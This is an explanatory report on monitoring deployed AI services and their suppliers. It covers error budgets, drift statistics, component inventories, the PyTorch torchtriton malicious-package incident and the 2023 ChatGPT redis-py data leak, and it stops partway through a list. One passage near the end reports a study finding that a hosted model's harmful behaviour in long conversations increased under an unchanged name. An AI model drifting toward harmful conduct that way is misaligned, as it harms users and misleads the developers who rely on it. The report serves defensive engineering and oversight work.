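# Monitoring deployed AI services for incidents, including failures in suppliers' models and software

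## The parts of an AI service and the monitoring methods it inherited

An AI service is a product that relies on one or more AI models, together with the software and machines around them. Its developer, the organisation that builds the service and offers it to users, seldom makes all of it. The model often belongs to another company and runs on that company's computers, much of the code comes from open-source projects, and the developer usually rents its servers. Monitoring means measuring such a service repeatedly while people use it, to notice when something has gone wrong and find out why. An incident is an event in which the service fails, is broken into, or causes or nearly causes harm.

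Most of the methods for monitoring AI services are older than the services. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) trace them to DevOps, a way of working that had taken shape by 2008 and built automated checks into every stage of writing and running software. MLOps later applied the same practices to machine-learning systems. A way to measure whether a model's inputs have changed came from banking, and the practice of listing a product's parts came from software security. These methods still work on AI services within limits, which most of this section describes.

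### One service and its parts

Suppose a software company sells a customer-support assistant to an online retailer. A shopper asks whether she can return shoes she has worn once. The company's code, running on a cloud host's servers, searches a database of the retailer's help pages for passages on returns. It adds those passages to the question and passes the text to a routing library, an open-source package that forwards requests to whichever model the developer has chosen. The library sends the request over the network to a hosted model, which runs on its supplier's machines. The answer comes back along the same path, and a copy of the conversation goes to a vendor that stores the logs.

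The software company is the developer here (EU law calls it the provider). The retailer is the deployer, an organisation that uses an AI service in its own work. A supplier is anyone whose model, software, hosting or data handling the assistant depends on, including the volunteers who maintain the routing library. A company's role depends on the service. For example, the firm behind the hosted model is a supplier to the assistant and the developer of its own chat product.

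| Part | Who controls it | What the developer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The model supplier, down to the weights and the chips | Requests, replies, error codes, response times, the version name the supplier reports |
| Routing library | Its maintainers write each release; the developer picks which one to install | All of the code, if anybody reads it |
| Document database | A vendor runs the engine; the developer loads documents that the retailer wrote | The documents, the searches and their speed |
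| Cloud host | The host runs the hardware and network; the developer runs its own virtual machines | Load and errors on its own machines, and the host's status page |
| Log vendor | The vendor, once the conversations arrive | What it sent, but not who else has opened it |

The retailer sees less than this, perhaps only the conversations and the complaints. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh use the example of a customer-service chatbot and conclude that, in general, each party can see and control only the parts it manages directly. They add that what counts as one part depends on the observer's position. The hosted model is a single row in the table, but Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, describe several components behind such a model at Microsoft: a gateway that receives requests, a load balancer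 that distributes them, and an inference engine that loads the model's weights and runs it on clusters of graphics processors (GPUs). A customer who gets an error cannot tell which of these components produced it.

*Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined 705 failures reported by people who run open-source language models themselves. It traced the main reliability problems to the software environment, configuration and deployment rather than to flaws in the models. The reports probably underrepresent model flaws, because users are more likely to report a program that stops than one that runs but answers badly. The finding is still a good reason to monitor the parts in all five rows, not just the model.

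Incident response follows a standard order, which *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes as practised at Microsoft. Detection opens a ticket, either because a measurement crossed an automatic monitor's threshold or because a person complained. Triage assigns the ticket to a team. Diagnosis looks for the cause, and mitigation stops the damage, often before anyone fully understands the cause. One monitor in the study raises a high-severity incident when more than 4% of calls to a service have failed over the past hour, and it attaches a tally of the errors. In the example shown, the tally pointed to an expired secret key.

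For the support assistant, triage means asking how many shoppers the fault affects, how badly, and which part it comes from. Escalation means passing the signal to people with the authority to act: someone at the developer who is allowed to switch the assistant off, then the supplier, the retailer, and in some cases the authorities. Routing errors cause delays even inside one company. Chen and colleagues report that in Microsoft's records, about 9% of the tickets that monitors opened went to the wrong team at first, compared with 14.3% of the tickets on generative AI that people opened. When the fault lies with a supplier, the developer has a harder job because it cannot reassign the ticket and has to open a new one in the supplier's queue.

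### Service-level objectives

A service-level objective is a numerical target, such as answering 99.9% of requests correctly and on time over 30 days. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, the amount of failure the developer has decided to accept. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so the budget allows 43.2 minutes of complete failure, or one failed request in every thousand throughout the 30 days.

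*The Calculus of Service Availability*, written by Google engineers in 2017, gives the usual reason for accepting some failure. The user's laptop, home wifi and internet provider fail far more often than a good service does, so nobody notices the last fraction of a percent of availability. It makes exceptions for pacemakers and antilock brakes. The error budget also settles arguments between people who want to release new features and people who want stability. Releases go ahead until the budget is gone, and then all changes stop except urgent security fixes and repairs to whatever used it up.

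Suppliers spend the budget too. AWS's *Availability with dependencies*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, separates hard dependencies, without which a service cannot work, from soft ones, whose absence users can tolerate for a while. Since every hard dependency must be up at the same moment, the best availability a service can reach is the product of all of theirs. Take five independent parts at 99.9% each:

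0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.995

That is 99.5% availability, or about 3.6 hours of failure in a 30-day month. The assistant is down five times as long as any one supplier, even though every supplier has kept its promise. The developer's own bugs add to this downtime.

The same calculation shows how removing a hard dependency raises availability. If the assistant refuses to answer until the log vendor confirms that it has stored the conversation, the log vendor is a hard dependency. If the developer's code instead queues the log entry and answers anyway, four parts remain in the product, the maximum availability rises to 99.6%, and downtime falls by about 43 minutes a month. The multiplication assumes that the parts fail independently. A database on the same cloud host as the assistant will often go down with it, and overlapping outages make total downtime somewhat shorter than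 the formula predicts. With backups, shared failures have the opposite effect and make downtime longer than predicted. *The Calculus of Service Availability* notes that three copies of a database at 99.9% each would in theory give nine nines, but that real systems fall far short because one network failure can take out several copies at once.

Google's rule of thumb is that a critical dependency needs one more nine of availability than the service that relies on it, such as 99.999% for a service with a 99.99% target. In the article's example, a service with that target can fail for 53 minutes a year. Five critical dependencies at 99.999% account for 26 of those minutes. The other 27 have to cover one full outage and three partial outages that each affect a fifth of users. Together these equal 1.6 full outages, which leaves 17 minutes per full outage: two for monitors to raise an alert, five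 for an engineer to start work, and ten for the fix. An assistant whose hosted model manages only 99.9% cannot come close to a 99.99% target unless it can switch to a substitute model when the usual one fails, which is called failover.

A monthly error total is no use for deciding whether to page an engineer at night. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of its handbook for reliability engineers, rejects the obvious alternatives. An alert that fires whenever the error rate over ten minutes passes 0.1% could go off 144 times a day, every day, while the service still met its monthly objective. Requiring the errors to persist for an hour is worse, because a total outage would cause 140% of the errors allowed for the month before anyone was alerted.

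Alerts work when they are based on the burn rate, which is how fast errors use up the error budget relative to an even rate over the month. For a 99.9% objective, a steady 0.1% failure rate is a burn rate of 1 and empties the budget in 30 days. At a burn rate of 10, the budget lasts three days, and in a total outage, a burn rate of 1,000, it lasts 43 minutes. Google recommends paging an engineer when 2% of the budget is used in one hour (a burn rate of 14.4, or 1.44% of requests failing) or 5% in six hours (a burn rate of 6). If 10% is used in three days, an ordinary ticket that can wait until the next working day is enough. Each rule also checks a shorter window, five minutes for the one-hour rule, so that the alert stops soon after the errors do.

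This scheme works poorly for services with little traffic. At ten requests an hour, a 99.9% objective allows seven failures in 30 days, and a single error uses up 13.9% of the budget and pages someone. A support assistant with a language version that has few users will see traffic this low on some nights. One remedy Google offers is artificial traffic, which here would be a script that sends the assistant test questions around the clock. But if a fault affects real users and not the script, the script's successes lower the error rate and the alert doesn't fire. Low traffic can also cause missed alerts. Ranganathan and colleagues found that little-used endpoints in Microsoft's model-serving system could degrade without triggering any, and they recommend thresholds that adapt to the traffic.

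### Drift, and the labels that never arrive

Everything so far depends on sorting requests into good and bad. For most web services, a good request is one that returned quickly without an error code, and a machine can count those. But the assistant's objective included the word "correctly", and error codes don't measure correctness. Banks that ran predictive models faced the same difficulty decades ago, and one of their solutions was to monitor the inputs instead.

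Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, outputs or accuracy, compared with a recorded baseline. The measure that banks use most is the population stability index (PSI). It starts from a set of categories, the share of cases that fell into each when the developer recorded the baseline (q), and the share that falls into each now (p):

PSI = sum over all categories of (p − q) × ln(p / q)

Both factors are positive when a share has grown and negative when it has shrunk, so every change adds to the total. Identical distributions give zero. Suppose 50% of shoppers' questions at launch were about deliveries, 30% about returns and 20% about payments, and the shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%.

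- Deliveries: (0.40 − 0.50) × ln(0.40 / 0.50) = 0.0223
- Returns: (0.30 − 0.30) × ln(0.30 / 0.30) = 0
- Payments: (0.30 − 0.20) × ln(0.30 / 0.20) = 0.0405

The index is about 0.063. By convention, a value under 0.10 needs no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 is worth checking, and one above 0.25 may mean rebuilding the model. A 50% rise in payment questions would therefore prompt no action.

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the thresholds to a 1994 book by Lewis, who also named the index, and finds no justification for them. Lewis tied them neither to a defined size of shift nor to the size of the sample. Sample size matters a great deal. When nothing has changed, the index multiplied by the number of cases follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than there are categories. With three categories, chance alone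 pushes that product above 6 only about one time in twenty. Fifty questions at an index of 0.063 give a product of about 3, which could easily be chance. A thousand questions at the same index give 63, which almost certainly reflects a real change.

Simulations by Potgieter and colleagues show how badly the fixed cut-off can perform. With 50 cases in ten categories and no real change, the index still passed 0.25 in almost a quarter of runs. With 500 cases and a real, moderate shift, it passed 0.25 in fewer than one run in a thousand. The second result is a slightly unfair test, because they set the true shift at 0.10, which the old rule would only flag for a closer look. Their criticism of using the cut-off on small samples still holds. They propose that the user decide beforehand how far any category may move, say five percentage points, and then test whether the data show a larger move.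 Under this rule, the ten-point rise in payment questions would count if there were enough questions to be sure of it.

Even a perfect drift measure does not measure accuracy, which is what the developer cares about. The assistant may handle shifted inputs well, and its accuracy can collapse even when the inputs haven't changed, as it will if the retailer shortens its returns period and nobody updates the help page. Measuring accuracy directly requires labels, the correct answers to compare with the system's own. Rao and colleagues quote a description of labels after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". A bank eventually gets its labels when borrowers repay or default, even if that takes years. The assistant's developer may never get them, because a shopper who receives a wrong answer may give up, phone the shop, or believe it. Pop-up surveys help little; one participant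 in the workshops behind the NIST report expected people to ignore them unless they were unhappy. Paying staff to check a sample of conversations produces labels, but slowly and for only a tiny fraction of the traffic.

The supplier of the hosted model can also change it without telling anyone. An index computed on shoppers' questions cannot detect such a change, so developers needed separate tests, which researchers developed from 2023 onwards.

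### Inventories, notices and pinned versions

The routing library needs a different kind of monitoring, because a fault in it may not visibly affect the service. A modern program installs dozens or hundreds of packages, most of which the developer never chose, because each library the developer picks may need others, which need more in turn. A component inventory, or software bill of materials (SBOM), is a machine-readable list of all these packages with their exact versions. Build tools can generate it automatically for each new release.

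A program can compare the list with published vulnerability notices, which give the package, the range of versions with the flaw and, usually, the version that repairs it. If the inventory contains version 1.4.2 of a library and a notice covers 1.3.0 to 1.4.5, the program reports a match, and a person decides how urgent it is. Many matches are harmless, since the flaw may be in a function that the service never calls. The method finds only published flaws in software that the developer installs. The developer's inventory cannot include software that the model supplier or the log vendor runs on its own machines.

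Without version pinning, an installer may fetch the newest release of a package that meets the stated requirements, so two builds a day apart can contain different code. A developer who pins a package fixes its exact version, and after that it changes only when someone deliberately updates it. A stricter form also records a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, and the installer rejects any file whose fingerprint differs. Because pinning also blocks automatic fixes, a package with a known vulnerability stays vulnerable until someone changes the pinned version. This makes pinning a poor choice without inventory checks.

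An early case in AI software involved PyTorch, an open-source library for building and running neural networks. The project publishes nightly builds, made every day from the latest code, for people who want to try it before a stable release. On 31 December 2022, the project announced that anyone who had installed the Linux nightly build with pip, Python's standard installer, between 25 and 30 December had also installed a malicious package (PyTorch, 2022). The build depended on a component called torchtriton, which the project kept on its own package index. Somebody had uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the public index, and pip gave the public index precedence.

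The impostor package contained code that copied data off the machine: the user's name, files from the home directory, the keys used to log in to other computers, and environment variables, where developers commonly keep credentials for outside services. The code ran only if a program explicitly loaded the package, which PyTorch did not do by default. Users of the stable releases were not exposed. The project learned of the package at about 16:40 GMT on 30 December. A code change removed the dependency at 22:49 that evening, according to a participant in the forum thread *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th and December 30th, 2022*. PyTorch also withdrew the affected builds, renamed the component, and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat of the attack.

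Detection took five days and the response about six hours. None of the inherited methods would have shortened those five days by much for a developer who used the nightly builds. Stealing files does not raise the error rate or shift the mix of inputs. An inventory would have listed torchtriton, but the malicious package had the same name as the real one, so the entry would have looked correct. Matching the inventory against published warnings would have found nothing until the project issued its own, and the AI Vulnerability Database added an entry later (AVID, 2023). Checking a recorded hash would have blocked the malicious package at installation, but people install nightly builds to get the newest version, which a hash recorded earlier would also block.

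Afterwards, a company that had an inventory for each build could look up which machines had installed the package and replace the credentials on those. Without one, somebody had to run the checking command that PyTorch supplied on each machine. The routing library in the support assistant deserves at least as much care, since it handles the keys to every model it calls. LiteLLM, a library of that kind, also had malicious releases in March 2026.

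### Wrong answers from a healthy service

The assistant tells the shopper with the worn shoes, politely and in good English, that she has 60 days to return them. The retailer allows 30 and takes back only unworn goods. None of the measures described so far detects this mistake. The reply took less than a second and carried a success code, so it doesn't count against the error budget. Questions about returns still make up their usual 30% of the total, and every package matches its pinned hash.

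Chen and colleagues gave this kind of failure its own category in their study of incident records from Microsoft's generative AI services, which cover June 2020 to February 2024. In 14.5% of the severe incidents they studied closely, the model ran and the service returned a result without an error, but the result was invalid. Some of these cases were poor or senseless answers to simple prompts. In others, a content filter let harmful text through or blocked harmless text. Problems outside the model can also cause such failures. For instance, worn-out GPUs could process requests incorrectly and produce gibberish.

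People rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents in the study, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services. The gap is partly because the AI services were new. Almost half were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. Making the existing monitors more sensitive would not have closed the gap, because they already raised false alarms in 11.0% of cases, compared with 3.8% for the other services.

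Of the 156 severe incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues collected between April and June 2025, automatic checks caught 115, or 74%, before a customer complained. This is better than the earlier figures, but it comes from a different system and a narrower selection of incidents. About three-quarters of the incidents produced the standard code for an internal server error, which is what monitors are best at finding, and only around five involved invalid output from a misconfigured model. Both studies include only incidents that somebody noticed, so they can't show how many wrong answers went unnoticed.

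Checking each part separately has a similar gap, because a service can fail without any single component failing. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) opens a chapter on such outages with a day in 2019 when people searching Google Maps for places in Japan mostly could not find them. Google's engineers got an alert that day, but missing search results are far easier to detect automatically than a wrong returns policy, which looks like a right one to anybody who does not know the policy.

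In *AI in SRE*, Google reliability engineers Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues write that service-level objectives and error budgets remain the industry standard, but they acknowledge that conventional measurements catch only failures that someone has already thought of. To address this, Google uses Detectr, a system in which a language model groups complaints from support tickets, forums and social media and picks out emerging outages that the metrics missed. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that many outages reached the right team mainly through Detectr. However, it depends on users knowing that something is wrong, and the shopper will not complain until the retailer sends her shoes back.

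## 2023 to 2024: a library fault at ChatGPT and the first guidance on suppliers

On Monday 20 March 2023, some users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat service, found the titles of strangers' conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI took the service offline. The fault was in redis-py, an open-source library that OpenAI's servers used to look up user information, and the language model had worked normally. The fault exposed data that day because OpenAI had changed its own software overnight. Within the week, OpenAI published a technical post-mortem detailed enough to distinguish faults in the library from OpenAI's own mistakes.

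### A reply meant for someone else

Redis is a database that keeps its data in memory so that it can respond quickly. OpenAI explains in the post-mortem that ChatGPT's servers kept copies of user information in Redis to avoid querying the main database for every request. The redis-py library carried requests from OpenAI's Python code to a cluster of Redis machines through a shared pool of open connections. It reused each connection once the previous request had finished.

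A connection behaved like two queues, one for requests going out and one for replies coming back. The code put a request on the first queue, took the next reply off the second, and returned the connection to the pool. This works as long as every request that goes in is followed by somebody taking out its reply. Suppose Ann opens ChatGPT and the server asks Redis for her chat titles:

1. The server puts Ann's request on a connection.
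2. Something cancels the request before the server has collected the reply.
3. The connection goes back to the pool anyway, with Ann's reply still to come.
4. Ben opens ChatGPT. The server picks up the same connection, asks for Ben's titles, and takes the first reply in the queue, which is Ann's.
5. Ben's own reply stays behind for whoever uses the connection next.

The entry for the flaw in the US government's vulnerability database, NVD's *CVE-2023-28858*, describes replies reaching unrelated users "in an off-by-one manner". Most of these mix-ups ended in a server error, because the reply was the wrong type of data for the request, and the user had to try again. But if a request for a list of titles received another user's list of titles, the server accepted it because the data type matched.

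The bug occurred only when a request was cancelled at a particular moment. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI made a server change that unintentionally caused a spike in cancelled Redis requests. From then on, each connection had a small chance of returning someone else's data.

Users could see other people's chat titles, and the first message of a new conversation may also have appeared in another person's history if both people were active at about the same time. OpenAI later found that the bug might also have revealed payment information for 1.2% of the subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, who were active between 1 a.m. and 10 a.m. This included names, email addresses, payment addresses, and the type, expiry date and last four digits of credit cards, but never full card numbers. Some of it went out in subscription emails sent to the wrong people, and some could appear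 when another subscriber opened the page for managing a subscription. OpenAI believed that very few people's details had reached anyone else, because a stranger had to open one of those emails or load that page during the nine hours. It had confirmed no earlier leaks but could not rule them out.

The post-mortem does not mention an automatic alert. Most of the corrupted connections produced server errors, which could in principle have triggered one, but the error rate could easily have been too low. If the bug had made 0.5% of requests fail for nine hours on a service with a 99.9% objective, the burn rate would have been 5 and the failures would have used 6.25% of the month's error budget. None of Google's recommended alerts would have fired. Even from an alert, the engineers would have learned only that requests were failing, and the serious problem was among the requests that succeeded.

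A component inventory would not have helped either, because it would have listed redis-py but there was no published notice to match it against. *CVE-2023-28858* (2023), a page from the makers of Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, dates the vulnerability record to 26 March, six days after the leak. The record exists because of the reports about ChatGPT.

### The library's share and OpenAI's

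The bug was in the redis-py library. A program that takes a connection from a shared pool should be able to assume that it contains no leftover reply, so redis-py should have closed or emptied the connection after a request was cancelled. Any company that used the library in the same way could have had the same leak.

OpenAI's share of the responsibility is larger than the post-mortem suggests when it opens by mentioning "a bug in an open-source library". OpenAI made the change that set off the cancellations. It also had no effective check that cached data belonged to the user requesting it before the data was displayed, and added one after the incident. Such a check is simple to build. The server stores an account number with every cached entry and compares it with the account making the request. If they differ, the server discards the reply and queries the main database instead.

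That check would have stopped the leak even if nobody at OpenAI had known about the bug in redis-py. It also lets software count failures that would otherwise go unnoticed. Even one reply that belongs to another customer is unacceptable, so the developer can page an engineer at the first mismatch. For a developer who cannot read every line of every library, such checks are probably a better use of time than trying to find each supplier's bugs in advance.

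OpenAI handled the repair well. As soon as it identified the bug, it sent the library's maintainers a patch, and it praised them for releasing a fix quickly. OpenAI also searched its logs to confirm that messages were available only to the right users, combined several sources of data to identify the people affected by the leak, and notified them. It improved its logging so it could tell if the problem came back, which suggests that the earlier logs had not made this easy. It restored all but a few hours of chat history.

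The fix was incomplete. Versions 4.3.6, 4.4.3 and 4.5.3 of redis-py changed how the library handled a cancelled pipeline, which is a batch of commands sent together. According to a second vulnerability record, reproduced in the Gentoo Linux bug tracker, versions up to and including 4.5.3 could still leak data after an ordinary command was cancelled. A developer who read the first notice, installed 4.5.3 and closed the ticket was still running a library with the same kind of fault.

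The severity score could have misled developers too. Ubuntu lists the first flaw at 3.7 out of 10, or "Low". Its page still marks the redis-py package in Ubuntu 26.04 as vulnerable, three years after the maintainers fixed the flaw. The score describes the flaw in the library generally and cannot reflect whether a particular service uses the library to retrieve payment details, so the developer has to judge that risk.

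### What NIST and ISO asked of developers

On 26 January 2023, less than two months before the leak, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had released its *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It has four parts, called functions. "Govern" covers policies and who is in charge, "map" covers working out what a system consists of and what could go wrong, "measure" covers testing and monitoring, and "manage" covers acting on the results. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists outcomes to reach under each function and warns that they are not a checklist.

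The items are short and do not specify what proof would be enough, so the last column below gives examples of what might convince an outsider for the customer-support assistant from the previous section.

| Item | The duty in plain words | Evidence the assistant's developer could show |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 6.1 | Have rules for the AI risks that come with outside parties, including the risk of infringing their rights | A list of suppliers with a responsible person for each, and records of suppliers approved or turned down |
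| GOVERN 6.2 | Have a plan for failures in outside data or outside AI systems that the company considers high-risk | The plan, and the dated results of a drill in which staff cut off the hosted model |
| MANAGE 3.1 | Regularly monitor what outside parties supply, and apply and record controls | Inventory scans, each supplier's error rates, and the decision made about every warning |
| MANAGE 3.2 | Include pre-trained models in regular monitoring and maintenance | Test results for each model version, with dates |
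| MANAGE 4.1 | Carry out a monitoring plan after release, covering user reports, overrides, incident response, recovery, changes and retirement | Complaints followed through to a decision, and a log of changes that engineers can compare with the error graphs |

A written policy on its own is weak evidence for any of these, because it shows only that the policy exists. The drill is much better evidence because it can fail, and a developer who has run one knows how long the switch took and what broke.

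GOVERN 6.2 fits the ChatGPT incident poorly because it covers "third-party data or AI systems deemed to be high-risk", and redis-py was neither data nor an AI system. Hardly anyone would have considered a library for connecting to a cache high-risk before 20 March, either. MANAGE 3.1 fits better because it covers third-party "resources" of any kind. The most useful item would have been MANAGE 4.1, which includes change management. If errors begin at 1 a.m. and the log shows a server change at 1 a.m., an engineer can probably tell what to undo, regardless of who wrote the faulty code.

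NIST also published a Playbook of suggested actions for each item. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, by the US advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), summarises part of it. For MANAGE 3.1, the suggestions include watching suppliers for irregular releases, sparse documentation and incomplete records of software changes. These signs help when choosing between libraries but are less useful when a well-run project mishandles one unusual sequence of events.

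On 26 July 2024, NIST added a companion profile that applies the framework to generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text and images. The profile partly covers cases like redis-py because it lists software libraries, alongside datasets and pre-trained models, among the outside components that developers may not have vetted properly. NIST also acknowledges that when a system has many such components, it may be hard to trace a problem to one of them.

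The profile is more specific than the original framework about what to record. For each generative AI system, NIST suggests listing the underlying models, their versions and how the developer gets access to them, along with known issues from the company's own bug reports and from public sources such as the vulnerability database. It also suggests making sure staff can deactivate the system when necessary, and reviewing the response after each incident to find gaps. For the support assistant, good evidence would be an inventory entry that names the exact model version in use, and a review of a past incident that led to a change.

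The profile's suggested actions under GOVERN 6.2, as listed on myctrl.tools, a website that catalogues such controls, include looking for over-reliance on third parties, recording incidents that involve their systems, and continuously monitoring those systems. Others concern backups, including of model weights, and testing what happens when the service switches to a substitute. The assistant's developer can do most of this, but it cannot back up a hosted model's weights if the supplier has never released them. It has to use a different model as its backup and test how that model handles questions about returns.

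ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers many of the same topics. It describes a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and regular reviews through which a company controls its AI work. An outside auditor can certify that a company meets the standard. A NIST document that matches the framework's items to a final draft of the standard lists separate controls for suppliers, operation and monitoring, event logs, allocating responsibilities, and communicating incidents.

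In practice, an auditor visiting the assistant's developer could ask for:

- a document that assigns each task to the developer, the retailer or a supplier, including who tells whom when something breaks (allocating responsibilities)
- the criteria for choosing the model supplier and the log vendor, and the latest review of each (suppliers)
- the monitoring plan, with a few real alerts and what staff did about them (operation and monitoring)
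- logs detailed enough to reconstruct one shopper's conversation, including the model version that answered (event logs)
- the notice that the retailer would receive after an incident, and the list of people it would go to (communicating incidents)

NIST matches GOVERN 6.1 and GOVERN 6.2 to the same two controls, one on allocating responsibilities and one on suppliers. A company could therefore document its suppliers well and still be unprepared for one of them to fail. Certification also applies to the management system, so it would not have revealed the fault in redis-py.

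In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, as a note at the top of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) now states. None of those subjects concerns suppliers. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, renamed the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, with SI standing for "super intelligence". The draft keeps the four functions. According to a notice on NIST's *Govern*, the Playbook page for the first function, the Playbook will follow once the framework is final. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, so the first regular review of 42001 is due by the end of 2028.

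### Who ought to answer

A developer could follow these documents fully and still not know who is answerable to Ann when her data appears on Ben's screen. NIST has not settled this either. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), its bulletin on the results of a May 2026 workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants, lists clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users as future work. Laws have since given some of these roles binding duties, but the argument over who is responsible predates those laws and affects how people interpret them.

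The simplest position is that the company facing the user is responsible for everything it ships. Ann has an account with OpenAI, but she has never heard of redis-py and cannot investigate it. OpenAI chose the library, earned money from the service that used it, and could switch that service off. If a company could avoid responsibility by blaming a supplier, it would have less reason to check what suppliers provide. According to a review at Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, the difficulty of finding one responsible party had already led some to argue for strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was careful.

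This position fits the redis-py case well. OpenAI could read the library's source code, and it found and patched the bug itself. OpenAI's own code lacked the ownership check. Referring Ann to the maintainers would not have helped her, because they never held her data and could not have known that OpenAI was about to cause a spike in cancellations.

Holding the company that faces the user responsible works less well when that company cannot do what it is responsible for. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) gives an example from the EU's AI Act as then proposed. A customer who used an AI service for a purpose its provider had not intended could become legally responsible for how the provider had trained and tested the model. The customer could not comply, because it had no access to the model's development. Cobbe, Veale and Singh expected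 some customers to pretend that they had complied, while the company that built the model faced no obligation.

Cobbe and colleagues would prefer responsibility to follow what each party controls. They describe an "accountability horizon", the point in a supply chain beyond which a company cannot see. Most companies know whom they deal with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with, but little beyond that. A model's supplier does not know all the ways its customers use it, and the customers do not know how the supplier trained it. Often nobody knows enough about both its training and its uses to assess the risks reliably. If that is right, it is a serious problem for both NIST's framework and the AI Act, which rely on somebody being able to make that assessment.

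The horizon explains little about the redis-py case, however, because the library was one step away from OpenAI and its code was open to anyone. OpenAI could have found the bug, but either didn't look or looked and missed it. It therefore matters a great deal here whether responsibility should depend on what a company knew or on what it could have found out. The case for tying responsibility to knowledge is much weaker if knowledge means only what the company actually knew.

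For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI. Many regarded the questions in responsible-AI guidelines as outside their agency, capability or responsibility. A summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute attributes this to modularity, the practice of building software from parts that people can use without understanding how they work inside. Modularity makes large systems possible, but it also splits up the knowledge that someone would need to feel responsible. Twenty-seven interviews cannot show how common the attitude is, but they suggest that a rule based on what people happen to know would excuse many AI developers and give companies a reason to know less.

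A rule based on control works better. It makes the maintainers responsible for repairing the library, and OpenAI responsible for the server change, the missing check and the data. This is close to what happened, except that OpenAI also wrote the first patch. Deciding in advance which suppliers matter is harder. Cobbe and colleagues recommend concentrating on the parts that determine a system's results and worrying somewhat less about supporting parts that a developer could replace. A library for reaching a cache would normally count as a supporting part, but on 20 March a fault in one determined whose data appeared on the screen. Cobbe and colleagues also leave open how to divide responsibility in a particular case, and say they are not offering concrete proposals. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, an explainer for the Ada Lovelace Institute, says that open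 source also makes it harder to divide responsibility between developers and deployers.

Lawyers who advise companies tend to start with the contract, in which the customer and the supplier can agree in advance who must report a fault, how quickly, and who pays. This suits companies that can negotiate, and it produces the kind of document an ISO auditor wants to see. But Gilbert + Tobin's *AI in your supply chain*, an Australian law firm's commentary on the work of Cobbe and colleagues, concedes that the problem of many contributors "has long bedevilled technology contracting".

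Smaller customers usually cannot negotiate terms. Cobbe and colleagues describe AI suppliers that offer only standard terms, disclaim liability for how their services are used, and reserve the right to change or withdraw them. The supplier has many customers and can do without any one of them, while a customer may have built its whole product on the supplier's model. Contract terms also do not always settle the legal position. In data protection cases, the EU's highest court has consistently held that who actually controls the processing matters more than what the parties agreed in writing.

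Contracts help least in the redis-py case. OpenAI used the library for free under an open-source licence that provides the code without a warranty, so it had no promised repair time to enforce and nobody to claim against. The maintainers chose to fix the bug quickly. Even a generous contract between OpenAI and its supplier would have given Ann no rights against either of them.

For a fault like this one, the company that serves the user should answer to the user. It had the data, it could have prevented the leak, and it was the only party Ann could find. It can still recover its costs from a supplier under a contract, if there is one, and the supplier is still responsible for repairing its own part. The case for making the developer answer alone is weaker with a hosted model. The support assistant's developer can check whether a reply contains another shopper's name, but it cannot inspect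 or patch the model, and may not know that the supplier has changed it.

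## 2023 to 2026: testing whether a supplier has changed a hosted model

By the summer of 2023, many regular users of ChatGPT believed its best model, GPT-4, had become worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, tested this by giving the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questions on eight tasks. They used a low temperature, which makes a model pick its words less randomly, so that chance would explain little of any difference.

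The prime-number task drew the most attention. It used 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and prompts that called for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's average reply shrank from 638 characters to about four because the June version skipped the reasoning. That version called 98.7% of the numbers composite, so it was right about half the time.

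An earlier version of the study had used 500 numbers, all of them prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's accuracy on them fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* also tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime", the June version nearly always guessed "composite", and neither checked for divisors. On this reading, OpenAI had changed how the model tended to answer, and the model had lost no ability.

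The 84.0% score on the revised test is probably compatible with this criticism, even though the test looks like a reply to it. The critics left out composite numbers with a factor below 30, while Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew theirs at random. About two-thirds of the composites in their range end in an even digit or a 5. A model that called those composite and everything else prime would score about 84%.

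A program that expects a worked answer breaks if it receives "No", even if the model could still do the work, and the critics say much the same. A more important limit is that the two versions had different dates in their names. The study shows how much a model can change between labelled versions, but not that one changed under the same name. There is now evidence of such a change. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

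### What can change behind a name

A supplier can alter a hosted model in at least five ways without touching its name:

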